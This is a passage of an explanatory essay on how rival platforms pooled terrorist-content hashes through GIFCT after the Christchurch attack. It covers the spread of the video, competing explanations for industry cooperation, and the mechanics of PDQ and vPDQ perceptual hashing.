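# How rival tech platforms pooled terrorist-content detection after the Christchurch attack, and what AI developers can learn from it

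## The Christchurch video and the system that was already in place

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) is a non-profit organisation that technology companies fund and govern. Its members, many of them direct competitors, share a database of codes that identify known terrorist images and videos, and they follow a joint procedure when an attack has an online component. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube started it in 2017 as a loose consortium. It took its present form after 15 March 2019, when a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast part of the attack live on Facebook. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) are rivals too, and people who hope they will share costly safety work can look to GIFCT as a case where software firms have already done something similar. To interpret the case correctly, they need to know how much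 of GIFCT existed before the attack.

### The livestream and its copies

The attack took place during Friday prayers at the Masjid an-Nur and the Linwood Islamic Centre. Fifty-one people died and another 40 suffered gunshot injuries, according to New Zealand's Royal Commission of Inquiry into the attack. At 1.26 pm, before the attack began, the attacker posted links on his Facebook page to seven file-sharing sites that held copies of a manifesto. Two minutes later he posted a message on 8chan, a discussion board that attracted white supremacists, directing its users to that page. The livestream started at 1.33 pm and cut out at 1.51 pm, while he was driving from the first mosque to the second. The Commission concluded that the 8chan message enlisted people to spread the footage, as he had intended.

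The video had fewer than 200 views during the live broadcast and about 4,000 in all before Facebook took the original down, according to *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* (Rosen, 2019), the fullest account of the day from Facebook, written by its vice president for product management. No viewer reported the video during the broadcast. The first report came 29 minutes after the stream began, at about 2.02 pm by the Commission's timeline, some seven minutes after the attacker had driven away from the second mosque. Facebook did not fast-track the report, because at the time it did so for recently ended broadcasts only when the report concerned suicide. The company removed the video within minutes of hearing from the New Zealand police.

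Facebook's automatic detection missed the stream as well. Rosen said this was because such systems learn from many thousands of examples, and footage of this kind is rare. He added that if a system mistakenly flagged thousands of livestreamed video games, reviewers could miss footage of a real attack.

Copies of the video were already circulating by the time Facebook removed the original. Before Facebook knew about the video, an 8chan user had posted a link to a copy on a file-sharing site, and Rosen believed that the wider circulation started there. Many later copies were screen recordings that showed the same browser bookmarks toolbar as the 8chan copy. Tech Against Terrorism, which helps smaller platforms deal with terrorist material, reported in *New Zealand attack and the terrorist use of the internet* (2019) that it had found the video on YouTube, on the video sites LiveLeak and BitChute,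 on the forum Kiwifarms and as a downloadable torrent file, with further links on Facebook, Reddit and 8chan. Most of the small file hosts that held the manifesto removed it quickly, but a few sites with a record of hosting questionable material still had working links to the manifesto and the full video eleven days later. The Royal Commission recorded that some people saw the footage unintentionally when it played automatically in their feeds, and that survivors saw it in hospital.

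People spread the video for different reasons. Rosen described a core group that kept re-uploading edited versions to defeat Facebook's filters, television channels and news sites that showed parts of it, and ordinary users who shared it out of curiosity or to condemn it. Tech Against Terrorism argued that the video went viral only after mainstream media had published it, but its analysis gives no figures for this, and Rosen treated the broadcasts as one cause among several. Even well-meaning users made detection harder, because a phone recording of a television screen looks different from the original to a computer.

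### What Facebook and YouTube counted

Facebook reported that in the first 24 hours it removed about 1.5 million videos of the attack worldwide and blocked more than 1.2 million of those at upload. It first gave these figures in a tweet on 16 March, as Tech Against Terrorism noted, and its deputy general counsel repeated them two days later in a blog post, *Update on New Zealand* (Sonderby, 2019). The other roughly 300,000 copies, a figure Rosen also gave, were about a fifth of those Facebook caught. They got past the upload filter and were on the site for some length of time before Facebook found them.

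More copies may have got through, since nobody can count the ones Facebook never found. Sonderby and Rosen did not say how many people watched the 300,000 copies or how long those copies stayed up. The figure of 4,000 views covers only the original video. Some later accounts got the numbers wrong. *Platform companies unveil details on extremist content* (Wright, 2019) mistakenly reported 300,000 viewers instead of 300,000 copies, and Tech Against Terrorism's summary wrongly credited Facebook with preventing all 1.5 million uploads. All of the figures come from Facebook, and the Royal Commission did not test them because its terms of reference, in the New Zealand Government's *Royal Commission of Inquiry into the Terrorist Attack on Christchurch Mosques* (2019), excluded the activity of media platforms.

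YouTube published less, but its chief product officer, Neal Mohan, gave a radio interview three days after the attack. In the transcript, KETR's *YouTube's Chief Product Officer On How The Company Responded To Mosque Shootings* (2019), he describes about one upload a second at some points in the first few hours and removals in the tens of thousands. A few hours in, YouTube stopped waiting for its human moderators and took down everything its algorithms flagged. Mohan accepted that this would also remove footage from legitimate news organisations, which then had to appeal to get it back.

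Much of the trouble came from the number of different versions of the video. GIFCT announced within days that its members had shared digital fingerprints of more than 800 visually distinct videos related to the attack, along with web addresses and notes on how each company was enforcing its rules. One fingerprint would have been enough if everyone had re-uploaded the same file. Facebook fingerprinted the original to catch copies that looked similar, but screen recordings and re-cut versions got through, and the company resorted to an experimental tool that matched the soundtrack instead of the picture. The list of fingerprints kept growing after March. GIFCT's *Transparency Report* (2019), published in July, put New Zealand material at 0.6 per cent of a database of just over 200,000 entries, or about 1,200.

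The 1.2 million uploads that Facebook blocked are weak evidence of what the shared system added, because Facebook held the original video and fingerprinted it itself. Microsoft's *A tragedy that calls for more than words* (2019) came close to crediting the shared system with those blocks when it stated that the companies' shared database and related detection tools had been at work "more than a million times in 24 hours" against the video. But the post did not define what counted as a use or distinguish one company's fingerprints from another's.

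### What a hash is, and why a rival's is worth having

The fingerprints in these statements are hashes, short codes that software computes from an image, a video or a text. A hash identifies the item, but nobody can rebuild the item from it. For images and video, the companies need similar-looking items to produce similar hashes, so that a slightly altered copy still matches.

Suppose YouTube's staff remove a recruitment video, compute its hash and add the hash to the shared database. When someone later uploads the same video to Twitter, Twitter's software computes the upload's hash and finds a match in the database. Twitter then decides what to do under its own rules. In Google's *Partnering to help curb the spread of terrorist content online*, the joint statement that launched the database, the four founding companies wrote that a match would not trigger automatic removal and that each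 company would choose which hashes to contribute. According to GIFCT's transparency report, an entry has no link to the platform it came from or to any user's data, and a member can see what a hash stands for only when the hash matches content on its own service.

A platform wants its rivals' hashes because the same material appears on many services. Terrorists often upload one item to several services at once to reach more people, as GIFCT (2019) explained in a news update that July, and Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2017) argued that cleaning up a single site is not enough when terrorists "can jump from platform to platform." Without sharing, every company has to find each video separately, through a user report or a classifier, and then a reviewer usually has to watch it. With a rival's hash, the company can stop the video at upload. This helps small firms most, because they have the fewest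 reviewers. The contributor gives away little of commercial value, since it shares neither the video nor any information about its users.

A hash can match only content that someone has already found. As Mohan said in his interview, there is no reference file for such an attack a moment before it begins. Shared hashes therefore could not have stopped the Christchurch livestream. They could only help with the copies, and only after one company had obtained the footage, judged it and added its hash to the shared store. Heller, a fellow at Harvard's Carr Center for Human Rights Policy, added in *Combating Terrorist-Related Content Through AI and Information Sharing* (2019) that the system assumes users will report what they see. The live audience included people the attacker had invited, and no one reported the video for almost half an hour.

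### A database two years older than the attack

GIFCT and its shared database both predate the Christchurch attack, although GIFCT's best-known work came after it. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced the database on 5 December 2016, and Kokalitcheva (2016) reported the news that day in *Big Social Media Companies Team Up to Combat Terrorist Content*. The four companies set up GIFCT with a joint statement that Microsoft (2017) posted on 26 June 2017. Some of GIFCT's own documents give 1 August 2017 as the launch date, but that was the day of its first workshop, in San Francisco (Facebook, *Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism to Hold First Meeting*, 2017).

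The four companies came together in response to Islamic State, which recruited openly on Twitter, Facebook and other public sites in the mid-2010s. *Fighting Terror with Tech* (Fink and Saltman, 2025), written by two of GIFCT's senior staff, describes how the European Commission opened a forum in December 2015 to press social media companies on terrorist material, and how UN officials and individual governments called them to similar meetings. The companies' representatives began comparing notes in the hallways and over coffee, but they had no regular place of their own to do so. A recruiter might make contact on a large platform and then move the conversation to a small one, so each firm saw only part of what was going on.

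The database was working by the spring of 2017. Late that year it held more than 40,000 hashes, and seven more services had joined, including Snap, LinkedIn and the text-sharing site JustPaste.it, according to a joint update that Microsoft published. The companies reached their target of 100,000 hashes in 2018. When Heller described the pool in April 2019, it had 13 participants, and one of the four founders ran the database for the rest. Some members were also sharing web addresses. Twitter had begun in 2018 to tell other companies when posts on its service linked to terrorist material on theirs, and GIFCT started a wider trial of the same idea in January 2019, two months before the attack.

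Facebook, YouTube, Twitter and Reddit, the large services on which the video spread, were therefore all part of the arrangement on 15 March. 8chan, LiveLeak, BitChute, Kiwifarms and the file hosts that carried the manifesto were not.

### What the pool lacked

The founders defined terrorism differently from one another, so in 2017 they had agreed to use their database to share only material connected with organisations on the United Nations sanctions lists. Fink and Saltman specify the list as the Security Council's register of people and groups associated with al-Qaeda and Islamic State. The Christchurch attacker, a white supremacist who acted alone, was not on it, so the existing rule excluded his video from the database, however many members wanted it taken down. Heller observed that the database held mostly Islamic State material and could give governments a distorted picture of the risks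 in their own countries.

The companies set the rule aside within two days. Fink and Saltman date the 800 versions to the first 48 hours after the attack, and GIFCT filed them in a new "crisis bank" under the label New Zealand Perpetrator Content. In its transparency report, GIFCT justified the exception by saying that the material had spread very fast across platforms and that the New Zealand authorities had declared all of it illegal. The Royal Commission places the censor's ruling "days after" the attack, so the speed of the spread probably counted for more at first. This was the first time members had added material to the pool because of what an attacker had done and filmed, without a list to base the decision on.

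GIFCT's members also had no agreed plan for a crisis. Nine days after the attack, Microsoft proposed that technology companies create a "major event" protocol, work from a joint virtual command centre during an emergency, and discuss a category of "confirmed events" that would trigger extra measures at all of them together. Microsoft had helped to found GIFCT and is unlikely to have proposed these things if GIFCT already had them. Fink and Saltman later called the response to Christchurch GIFCT's first "incident response" protocol, but in March members relied on existing contacts and an existing database, without a common rule on when an emergency began or who should tell whom. GIFCT announced its first joint protocols for such incidents on 24 July 2019, a little over four months after the attack.

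## Bringing competitors together: reputation, regulation and a shared technical problem

Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Twitter compete for users, advertisers and engineers, and none of them had an obvious duty to make the others' services safer. Four things might explain why they cooperated. The companies may have shared a reputation, so that one firm's failure damaged public trust in all of them. They may have feared new laws and hoped joint action would delay or soften them. They may have faced a technical problem that no company could solve alone, because people can copy a video from one platform and upload it again to another that has removed it. Or they may have cooperated because sharing hashes takes little effort.

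More than one of these explanations can be true, but they lead to different predictions about when companies act together, which companies join and what they agree to do. Those predictions matter because direct evidence of motive is scarce. Executives explained their decisions in statements aimed at governments and customers, and insiders who later wrote about the period had their own arguments to make.

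### One firm's failure and its rivals' reputation

The best evidence for the reputational explanation comes from the chemical industry. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), Barnett and King treat reputation as a commons, a shared resource that any one user can spoil, like a fishery. Firms share a reputation when outsiders cannot tell careful firms from careless ones and so judge them all together. They can also be punished together. Because the US government could not work out which companies had contributed to toxic waste dumps, it charged all chemical producers a fee towards the clean-up.

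Barnett and King tested the idea on the US chemical industry. In December 1984 gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Five years later the industry's trade association launched Responsible Care, a code of conduct for its members. The researchers collected 92 smaller accidents between 1980 and 2000 and measured what each did to the share prices of other firms, drawn from a sample of 735. From roughly a year of trading before each accident, they estimated how a firm's shares normally moved with the market:

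expected return = a + b × market return

They subtracted this from the actual return and added up the differences through the fifth day after the accident. Before Bhopal, an average accident lowered the share value of other firms with operations in the same line of business by about 0.3 per cent. Between Bhopal and Responsible Care the loss was about 1.1 per cent, and afterwards it was negligible.

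The middle figure supports the theory that a crisis makes rivals' fortunes more interdependent. The comparison with the years before Bhopal is less reliable, since only about 4 per cent of the observations come from that period. Barnett and King also tested whether investors had simply stopped worrying as the years passed after Bhopal, and found no significant effect of time.

Barnett and King found that after Responsible Care began, accidents at member firms did less damage to the rest of the industry, but members had no more protection from other firms' accidents than non-members did. This is their most awkward result for the theory, because a company could stay out and enjoy the same benefit. They left open why firms joined at all. Lenox, in *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation* (2006), used ten years of data from the same industry and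 found evidence that firms take part to keep a generally useful institution going, rather than for a benefit only members get.

Protecting a reputation is also different from fixing the problem that threatens it. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether Responsible Care made its members cleaner. They weighted the toxic emissions of 3,606 chemical facilities from 1987 to 1996 by each chemical's toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and sector. Members improved no faster than non-members. In some models they improved more slowly, although that difference was not statistically significant after controlling for fixed differences between firms. The trade association had never expelled a member for failing to follow the code, and King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without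 explicit penalties. They contrasted it with the US nuclear industry, whose own safety body could report a plant to a government regulator with the power to shut it down.

Applied to social media, the theory predicts that Facebook's failure on 15 March 2019 would alarm companies that had played little part in it. Microsoft's response fits this prediction well. The company reported that relatively few people had tried to spread the video through its services, yet its president, Brad Smith, was the executive who publicly called for a joint response. In a Microsoft post that month, he warned that "the industry rightly will be judged" by what it had failed to stop, and argued that every company should help whether its technology had played "a big, small or no part" in the attack.

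Amazon also seems to fit the theory, though less clearly. In a GeekWire interview two months after the attack, Smith praised Amazon for joining the companies' commitments when it could have stayed out, since people had made little use of its services to spread the video. However, Amazon also owned Twitch, a livestreaming site, and had reason to fear that a later attacker would broadcast there. Apple did not take part, and Smith told the interviewer to ask Apple why. Its absence is only weak evidence against the theory, because Barnett and King's results imply that a company can benefit from a better industry reputation without joining anything.

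A theory that can explain both Amazon's presence and Apple's absence is hard to test on a handful of companies. King and Lenox found that larger and better-known firms were more likely to join Responsible Care, and GIFCT's founders are some of the best-known companies in the world. But they also ran the services that terrorists most wanted to use, so either their fame or their shared technical problem could explain why they joined. A closer equivalent of the chemical study would measure whether Twitter's or Google's business suffered when Facebook failed. Smith's remarks show that he expected outsiders to judge the industry as a whole, but not that customers or investors did.

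### Government pressure before the attack

The reputational and legal explanations overlap, because legislators are among the outsiders who might judge an industry as a whole. The legal explanation fits the timing better, since governments were pressing the companies well before Christchurch.

Brian Fishman, who led Facebook's work against terrorist and hate groups, described social media companies' early response to terrorism in a Brookings essay he wrote after leaving the company. In 2011 and 2012 the US National Counterterrorism Center briefed social media executives about Anwar al-Awlaki, an al-Qaeda preacher whose English-language videos had influenced recruits in Europe and North America. Fishman helped to organise some of these briefings. The companies sat through them, he recalled, but did not invest seriously in the problem until 2015, when Islamic State was using their services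 to inspire attacks and Western politicians were applying what he called intense but mostly informal pressure.

The shared database followed in December 2016. By then, Fink and Saltman write, the G7 and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, had joined the European Commission and the UN in pressing the large platforms. In its post, Microsoft credited GIFCT's creation in part to the "leadership and urging" of the British and the European Commission, and Computerworld gave a similar account in its report on the 2019 reorganisation. Some of the pressure was already becoming law. On 30 June 2017, four days after the companies announced GIFCT, Germany's parliament passed the Network Enforcement Act, which gave large social networks 24 hours from a complaint to remove manifestly unlawful posts, with fines of up to 50 million euros.

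The rivals were already cooperating before the Christchurch attack, with encouragement from governments. The attack therefore explains, at most, why they widened and formalised the arrangement.

The role of government pressure in causing that arrangement is less certain. Islamic State material increased at the same time as the pressure, and companies might have acted because of the material alone. Each firm also had a commercial reason to remove extremists because, as Fishman put it, a website overrun by Nazis will lose its ordinary customers just as a bar would. This commercial reason better explains why firms removed extremists from their own platforms than why they helped competitors do the same.

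Fishman's emphasis changed over time. In *Crossroads*, an essay from early 2019, when he still worked at Facebook, he maintained that technology companies had mostly started their counter-terrorism work voluntarily. In the later Brookings essay, he wrote that the work emerged only "after significant government pressure." Both can be true, since no law had ordered the companies to build what they built. The later account better explains the companies' motives, and it is an admission that reflects poorly on the industry. However, he was arguing in that essay against making platforms strictly liable for moderation mistakes, and showing that informal pressure had worked helped his argument.

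### Material that returns, and a cheap way to catch it

The technical explanation starts with how terrorist groups combine services. In *Crossroads*, Fishman sorted their online activity by function. A group needs places to store files, find an audience and talk privately, and few services do all of these well. In 2014 Islamic State used Twitter to reach people, but Twitter did not accept long videos, so the group's propagandists put them on YouTube, JustPaste.it or another host and posted links. If Twitter deleted a post, the video stayed on the host and could be linked again. Supporters could also replace a video that YouTube deleted by uploading it elsewhere and posting the new address on Twitter.

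Stricter enforcement on the big platforms also pushed material towards others. Fink and Saltman describe how a large and complex jihadist network spread across many services as the better-resourced companies began to remove content in bulk. When one company removed material, its rivals therefore had more to deal with, and copies that survived on their services could be uploaded to the first company's platform again. This shared problem explains the choice of a shared database better than reputation or law does. The companies could have published a code of conduct, as the chemical producers did, if they were worried only about their image, or hired lobbyists if they were worried only about legislators.

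Competitors could agree to share hashes partly because sharing takes little effort. Suppose a company adds a hash to the database and rivals use it to remove copies, which saves the company work later. If that saves more work than adding the hash took, the company gains by sharing, even if some rivals use hashes and contribute none. Free riders, companies that benefit from a joint effort without contributing their share, do most harm when contributors put in more than they get back. Cutting a chemical plant's emissions is often like that, because the plant's owner pays for the equipment while the improved reputation benefits the whole industry.

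Hashes take little effort to use only after a company has built the system for them. Connecting the shared database to a company's own enforcement tools takes significant engineering, according to Fishman's Brookings essay, and the teams that need this work done compete with other teams for engineers. Facebook, which hosted the database, relied at times on individual effort. During the response to Christchurch, one of its engineers made critical adjustments while on holiday in the Andes. In *Crossroads*, Fishman acknowledged that a small company might reasonably decide to spend its few engineers on something else. The low effort of using hashes therefore explains the founders' behaviour better than that of small firms.

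The companies most likely began pooling hashes of terrorist videos in 2016 because Islamic State was producing more propaganda and governments were applying more pressure. Both increased at the same time, so the record does not show clearly how much each mattered. A shared technical problem and an inexpensive remedy were not enough on their own, since the companies could have pooled hashes years earlier. Al-Qaeda's supporters were already distributing propaganda through web forums and separate file hosts in the 2000s, and by Fishman's account the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children had kept a database of hashes of child sexual abuse material since 1998.

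### Australia's law and the Christchurch Call

Events after the attack offer a second way to compare the explanations. Australia moved fastest, passing the Criminal Code Amendment (Sharing of Abhorrent Violent Material) Act on 4 April 2019, twenty days after the shootings. The Act covers recordings and streams, made by the perpetrator or an accomplice, of terrorist acts, murder, attempted murder, torture, rape and violent kidnapping. A company commits an offence if it does not "expeditiously" remove such material from its service. The maximum fine for a company is A$10.5 million or 10 per cent of its annual turnover, whichever is greater.

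The Act created a real legal threat for every platform, including those that had handled the video well. In Barnett and King's terms, it was a common sanction, like the clean-up fee on chemical producers. Although it did not require companies to cooperate, it gave each of them a legal reason to want its rivals' hashes, since a company now risked a fine for copies it failed to find on its own service. The Act came too quickly for the companies to prevent it with a joint plan, but they could still hope to influence what other governments did next.

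The companies' next joint step was public and came at a government's invitation. In Paris on 15 May 2019, New Zealand's prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, launched the Christchurch Call, a set of voluntary commitments to eliminate terrorist and violent extremist content online. Smith told GeekWire that the idea grew out of a meeting he had with Ardern in Wellington about six weeks before the launch. They modelled it on the Paris Call, a 2018 declaration on security in cyberspace that governments, companies and civil society groups had all joined. Seventeen governments and the European Commission supported the Christchurch Call at its launch. The United States, home to all the largest companies involved, did not join until 2021.

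Amazon, Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Twitter signed the Call and added a nine-point plan of their own, as Facebook (2019) announced that day. Each company was to carry out five of the points separately, covering terms of use, ways for users to report content, better detection technology, safeguards on livestreaming and regular transparency reports. The four joint points covered shared technology, a crisis protocol, education and research, and work against hatred and bigotry. Wright (2019) pointed out that none of the nine points was binding.

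The individual commitments are evidence against a purely technical explanation. A company can tighten its terms of use without help, and Twitter said this commitment would set expectations for users and provide a clear basis for removing content and closing accounts. Five rivals had no technical need to announce such changes on the same day in the same words, but they had a political reason, because heads of government were present, and a reputational one if the public was judging them together.

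The joint commitments fit the technical explanation much better. A crisis protocol, for instance, would help members share hashes while copies were still moving between services. Smith told GeekWire that the industry did not want protection against terrorism to be "a point of competition". He also said that all nine points built on work already under way, which would make sense if the companies agreed most readily to commitments that required little extra work. When the interviewer asked how they would hold one another to account, he listed further meetings in Jordan in June, at the G7 in August and at the UN in September, but did not mention a penalty for a company that broke its commitments.

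The companies presented all of this as an extension of their existing work. Their *Joint Statement in Support of Christchurch Call* (2019) described the Call as expanding on GIFCT, and expressed horror at the attack and a resolve to fight the hatred behind it. There is no reason to doubt that the people involved felt this, but a statement agreed by five companies for such an occasion is poor evidence of why each company acted.

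### From the July update to an independent body

GIFCT's update of 24 July 2019 supports two of the explanations. The companies extended the shared database from images and videos to web addresses that lead to terrorist material. That follows directly from the technical problem, since people use links on one service to find files on another. In the same update, GIFCT introduced its first transparency report and said that the companies had heard "loud and clear from government and civil society" that they should be more open. Publishing totals does not stop a video from coming back, so outside pressure is the better explanation for the report, and in this case GIFCT gave it as the reason. Pinterest and Dropbox joined at the same time, and GIFCT said that it especially wanted smaller companies to join.

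At a meeting that Ardern and Macron led at the United Nations in New York on 23 September, the members announced that GIFCT would become an independent organisation with its own executive director and staff. Amazon, LinkedIn and WhatsApp joined that day. *Next Steps for GIFCT* (GIFCT, 2019) said that the group had made progress since 2017 but that the attack and the "extraordinary virality" of the video showed a need to do more.

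Fink and Saltman later gave a practical reason for the change. As the consortium took on crisis response and more members, four companies could no longer run it between them. Applicants also had to meet standards on transparency and human rights, and an independent body was better placed than their competitors to judge whether they did. A small video site, for example, might hesitate to let Facebook or YouTube inspect its policies.

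Practical convenience does not explain where and with whom the members made the announcement, or the role they gave governments. GIFCT set up an Independent Advisory Committee, and the first members it named were the United States, Britain, France, Canada, New Zealand, Japan, the European Commission and the UN's counter-terrorism directorate. The committee could advise, but an industry-led Operating Board still governed GIFCT, contrary to Newshub's report that the technology giants would no longer run it. In its announcement GIFCT said the next steps were "best executed within an industry-led framework" with deep input from governments and civil society.

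That sentence is probably the closest the companies came to saying they would rather run the effort themselves than have governments run it. It is reasonable to infer that they offered governments a seat partly to keep legislators from going further, but they did not say so in the announcement, and they may have valued the advice for its own sake.

Some critics thought governments had gained too much. In July 2020, 15 human rights and digital rights organisations wrote to GIFCT's new executive director, Nick Rasmussen (Human Rights Watch, 2020). They warned that government participation in the committee increased the risk of extra-legal censorship, in which officials get content taken down through a private body without passing a law or going to court. The letter doesn't prove that any official did this, but it shows why informal pressure can suit both sides. A government can seek removals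 that its constitution might not let it order, and a company can respond without accepting a legal duty.

### Europe's one-hour rule

The European Union's law is the longest test of the legal explanation, because companies could see it coming for years. In September 2018, six months before Christchurch, the European Commission proposed a regulation on terrorist content that set a one-hour deadline for removals. The European Parliament backed its own version in April 2019, between the Australian Act and the Christchurch Call. Every joint step the companies took that year therefore came while a stricter European law was under negotiation. This timing is consistent with an attempt to influence the law, but it would have been the same if the companies were only responding to the attack.

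The EU adopted the regulation in April 2021, and it has applied since 7 June 2022. An authority in any member state can order a company to remove an item of terrorist content within one hour of receiving the order. If the authority has never sent the company such an order before, it normally gives at least 12 hours' notice of the procedure. Companies that persistently miss the deadline risk fines of up to 4 per cent of their worldwide turnover. Companies can appeal against an order, but Fishman predicted in his Brookings essay that few would have the lawyers to do this often and that appeals would take months or years.

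GIFCT had more than 35 member companies in 2025, according to Fink and Saltman, three years after the one-hour rule took effect. If the companies had built GIFCT to prevent this law, they would have had little reason to keep paying for it afterwards. Legal compliance alone does not explain its survival either, because the regulation does not require companies to use automated tools or share hashes with competitors. The shared technical problem is a better explanation, because the same videos still move between services whatever the law requires.

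The law may even have made sharing more attractive. A removal order applies to one item on one company's service, so copies on other services stay up. A company that uses a rival's hash to find those copies early has fewer orders to carry out within an hour. The companies also still had reason to impress lawmakers, because other legislation was on its way, including Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023.

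## Turning a video into a fingerprint that survives editing

A removal order or a user report points a company to one copy of a video. To find the other copies, the company needs a hash that still matches after someone saves the video in a different format, shrinks it or puts a caption on it. The Christchurch footage circulated in hundreds of such versions, and the hashes computers ordinarily use to compare files would have been different for each one.

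Engineers design those ordinary hashes, called cryptographic hashes, to change completely whenever the file changes at all. Ofcom's *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), a technical paper from Britain's communications regulator, gives the example of changing one pixel in an image, which produces a new hash that bears no resemblance to the old one. This makes cryptographic hashes ideal for proving that two files are identical but little use against re-uploads, because converting a picture from one format to another rewrites the whole file even when a viewer can see no difference.

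A perceptual hash describes the picture on the screen instead of the bytes in the file, so similar-looking pictures get similar codes. The drawback is that comparing two codes no longer gives a plain yes or no. Software has to measure how far apart they are, and somebody has to decide how small that distance must be to count as a match.

### From a picture to 256 bits

Facebook published the code for its image hash, PDQ, and its video hash, TMK+PDQF, in August 2019. Davis and Rosen (2019), in *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer*, explained that the company already used both and shared the resulting hashes of terrorist propaganda through GIFCT. Publication helped the pool because two companies can compare hashes only if they compute them the same way. Even small differences in software can change hashes slightly. According to the notes for a Go version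 of PDQ on pkg.go.dev, its hashes may not exactly match those from Facebook's program because the two resize images differently.

PDQ works in four steps. It first removes the colour, then shrinks and smooths the picture to a grid of 64 by 64 brightness values. Large and small copies of the same photograph look almost the same at this size.

It then applies a discrete cosine transform, which describes the grid as a mixture of wave patterns, each made of light and dark bands. Broad bands capture the layout of the picture, such as a bright sky over dark ground, and narrow bands capture fine detail. If f(x, y) is the brightness at column x and row y, then the strength of the pattern with u half-waves across and v half-waves down is, apart from a constant,

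F(u, v) = Σ f(x, y) × cos[π(2x + 1)u / 128] × cos[π(2y + 1)v / 128]

where the sum runs over all 64 columns and 64 rows. A large positive F means that the bright parts of the picture fall on the peaks of that pattern, and a large negative F means that the dark parts do.

In the third step, the software keeps a 16 by 16 block of these numbers, which represent the broadest patterns, and discards the rest. Compressing an image mostly disturbs fine detail, so the discarded numbers are the ones most likely to differ between copies. Finally, the software finds the median of the 256 remaining numbers and writes a 1 for each number above it and a 0 for each of the rest. Raising the contrast increases the numbers and their median by the same proportion, so the bits stay the same.

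The result is a code of 256 bits, usually written as 64 letters and digits. PDQ also produces a quality score from 0 to 100, which is low for pictures with few features, such as a nearly blank screen.

GIFCT describes its hashes as impossible to reverse-engineer into the original content. Nobody can recover the exact file from a 256-bit perceptual hash, but researchers have reconstructed recognisable images from PDQ hashes, according to a review of earlier work in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026). A hash therefore reveals somewhat more than its owner might assume, which is a reason to restrict who can download the shared database.

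### Counting the bits that differ

The usual way to compare two PDQ codes is to count the positions where they differ, a number called the Hamming distance. A scaled-down example, with invented codes of eight numbers instead of 256, shows how this works. The copy stands for the same picture after mild compression.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
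| Original, value | 9 | −4 | 6 | 1 | −7 | 3 | −2 | −5 |
| Original, bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy, value | 8 | −4 | 6 | −1 | −7 | 3 | 0 | −5 |
| Copy, bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The median is −0.5 in both cases. Compression changed three of the values slightly, and two of them, in positions 4 and 7, crossed the median. The hashes are 10110100 and 10100110, and the distance between them is 2. An unrelated picture might have the hash 01110010, which differs from the original in four of the eight places, the average for a random hash.

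Distances between ordinary PDQ hashes, like the distance of 2 above, are almost always even. Half the bits in each hash are ones, because half the values lie above the median, so if one bit turns from 1 to 0, another has to turn from 0 to 1. Sources differ slightly on the recommended threshold. Facebook's documentation, as quoted in a second package on pkg.go.dev, counts two pictures as a match at a distance of 31 or less, while *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (Dalins, Wilson and Boudry, 2019), a test by the Australian Federal Police and Monash University, puts the figure at 30. Because a distance of exactly 31 is rare, the two rules are nearly the same in practice.

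To see why 31 looks safe, suppose that two unrelated pictures produce two random codes. Each of the 256 bits then has an even chance of differing, and the distance follows a binomial distribution:

mean = 256 × ½ = 128

standard deviation = √(256 × ½ × ½) = 8

A distance of 31 is 97 below the mean, or about 12 standard deviations. The chance that two random codes come that close is roughly 1 in 10³⁷. (Requiring exactly half the bits to be ones barely matters, since it raises the standard deviation only to 8.02.) By this calculation, a company could check every picture ever uploaded without a false match.

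### Why real pictures come closer than chance

The hashes of real photographs are not completely random, however. McKeown and Buchanan (2023), in *Hamming distributions of popular perceptual hashing techniques*, compared each of a million Flickr photographs with 50 others picked at random, for a total of about 50 million comparisons. The mean distance between PDQ hashes was 128 bits and the standard deviation was 8.2, very close to the theoretical values for random codes. But the closest pair differed in only 10 bits, which could not plausibly happen by chance in 50 million comparisons.

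That pair may have been two shots of the same scene, since the researchers had removed only exact duplicate files. Their less extreme results are harder to dismiss. They recompressed 250,000 of the photographs and made another 12.5 million comparisons between different pictures. The closest pair was 64 bits apart. If the bits were independent, the chance of finding even one pair that close would have been about 3 in a billion.

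The coin-toss calculation assumes that each bit is independent, but a picture's layout determines many of them at once. Two portraits against a plain wall share their broadest light and dark areas even if they show different people. The problem is easier to see with a shorter hash. *MONET* (2026) describes building a large image dataset and removing duplicates with pHash, the 64-bit algorithm that inspired PDQ. It reports clusters in which a bee, a bird, a motocross rider and a coffee mug had hashes only one bit apart, because each was a small object on a uniform background.

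PDQ has four times as many bits, and its documentation recommends discarding any hash with a quality score of 49 or less, so its errors should be rarer than these. Shared graphics also make the hashes of different pictures slightly more alike. When McKeown and Buchanan added the same visual element to every photograph, the mean distance between unrelated ones fell from 128 bits to about 123. A logo that a propaganda outlet puts on all its releases might have a similar effect, but a drop of five bits is small compared with a gap of 97.

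### Adding time

The simplest video hash is a list of picture hashes taken from the video's frames. Facebook's parent company, Meta, calls its version vPDQ. According to *Python bindings for Facebook VPDQ hash*, a software package's documentation on PyPI, the program takes frames at a regular interval, such as one a second, computes a PDQ hash for each, and drops low-quality frames. To compare two videos, it looks for matching frames and calculates what share of each video has a match in the other.

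Suppose the known video has 60 usable frames, and 54 of them match frames in an upload. That is 90 per cent of the known video, which passes the documentation's example threshold of 80 per cent. Suppose also that the upload is a ten-minute news programme with 600 usable frames, so the 54 matching frames make up only 9 per cent of it. The documentation's example sets no minimum for this second share, so the programme counts as a match. A company that wanted to avoid matching news reports could set a minimum, but it would then miss other long videos that contain the clip.

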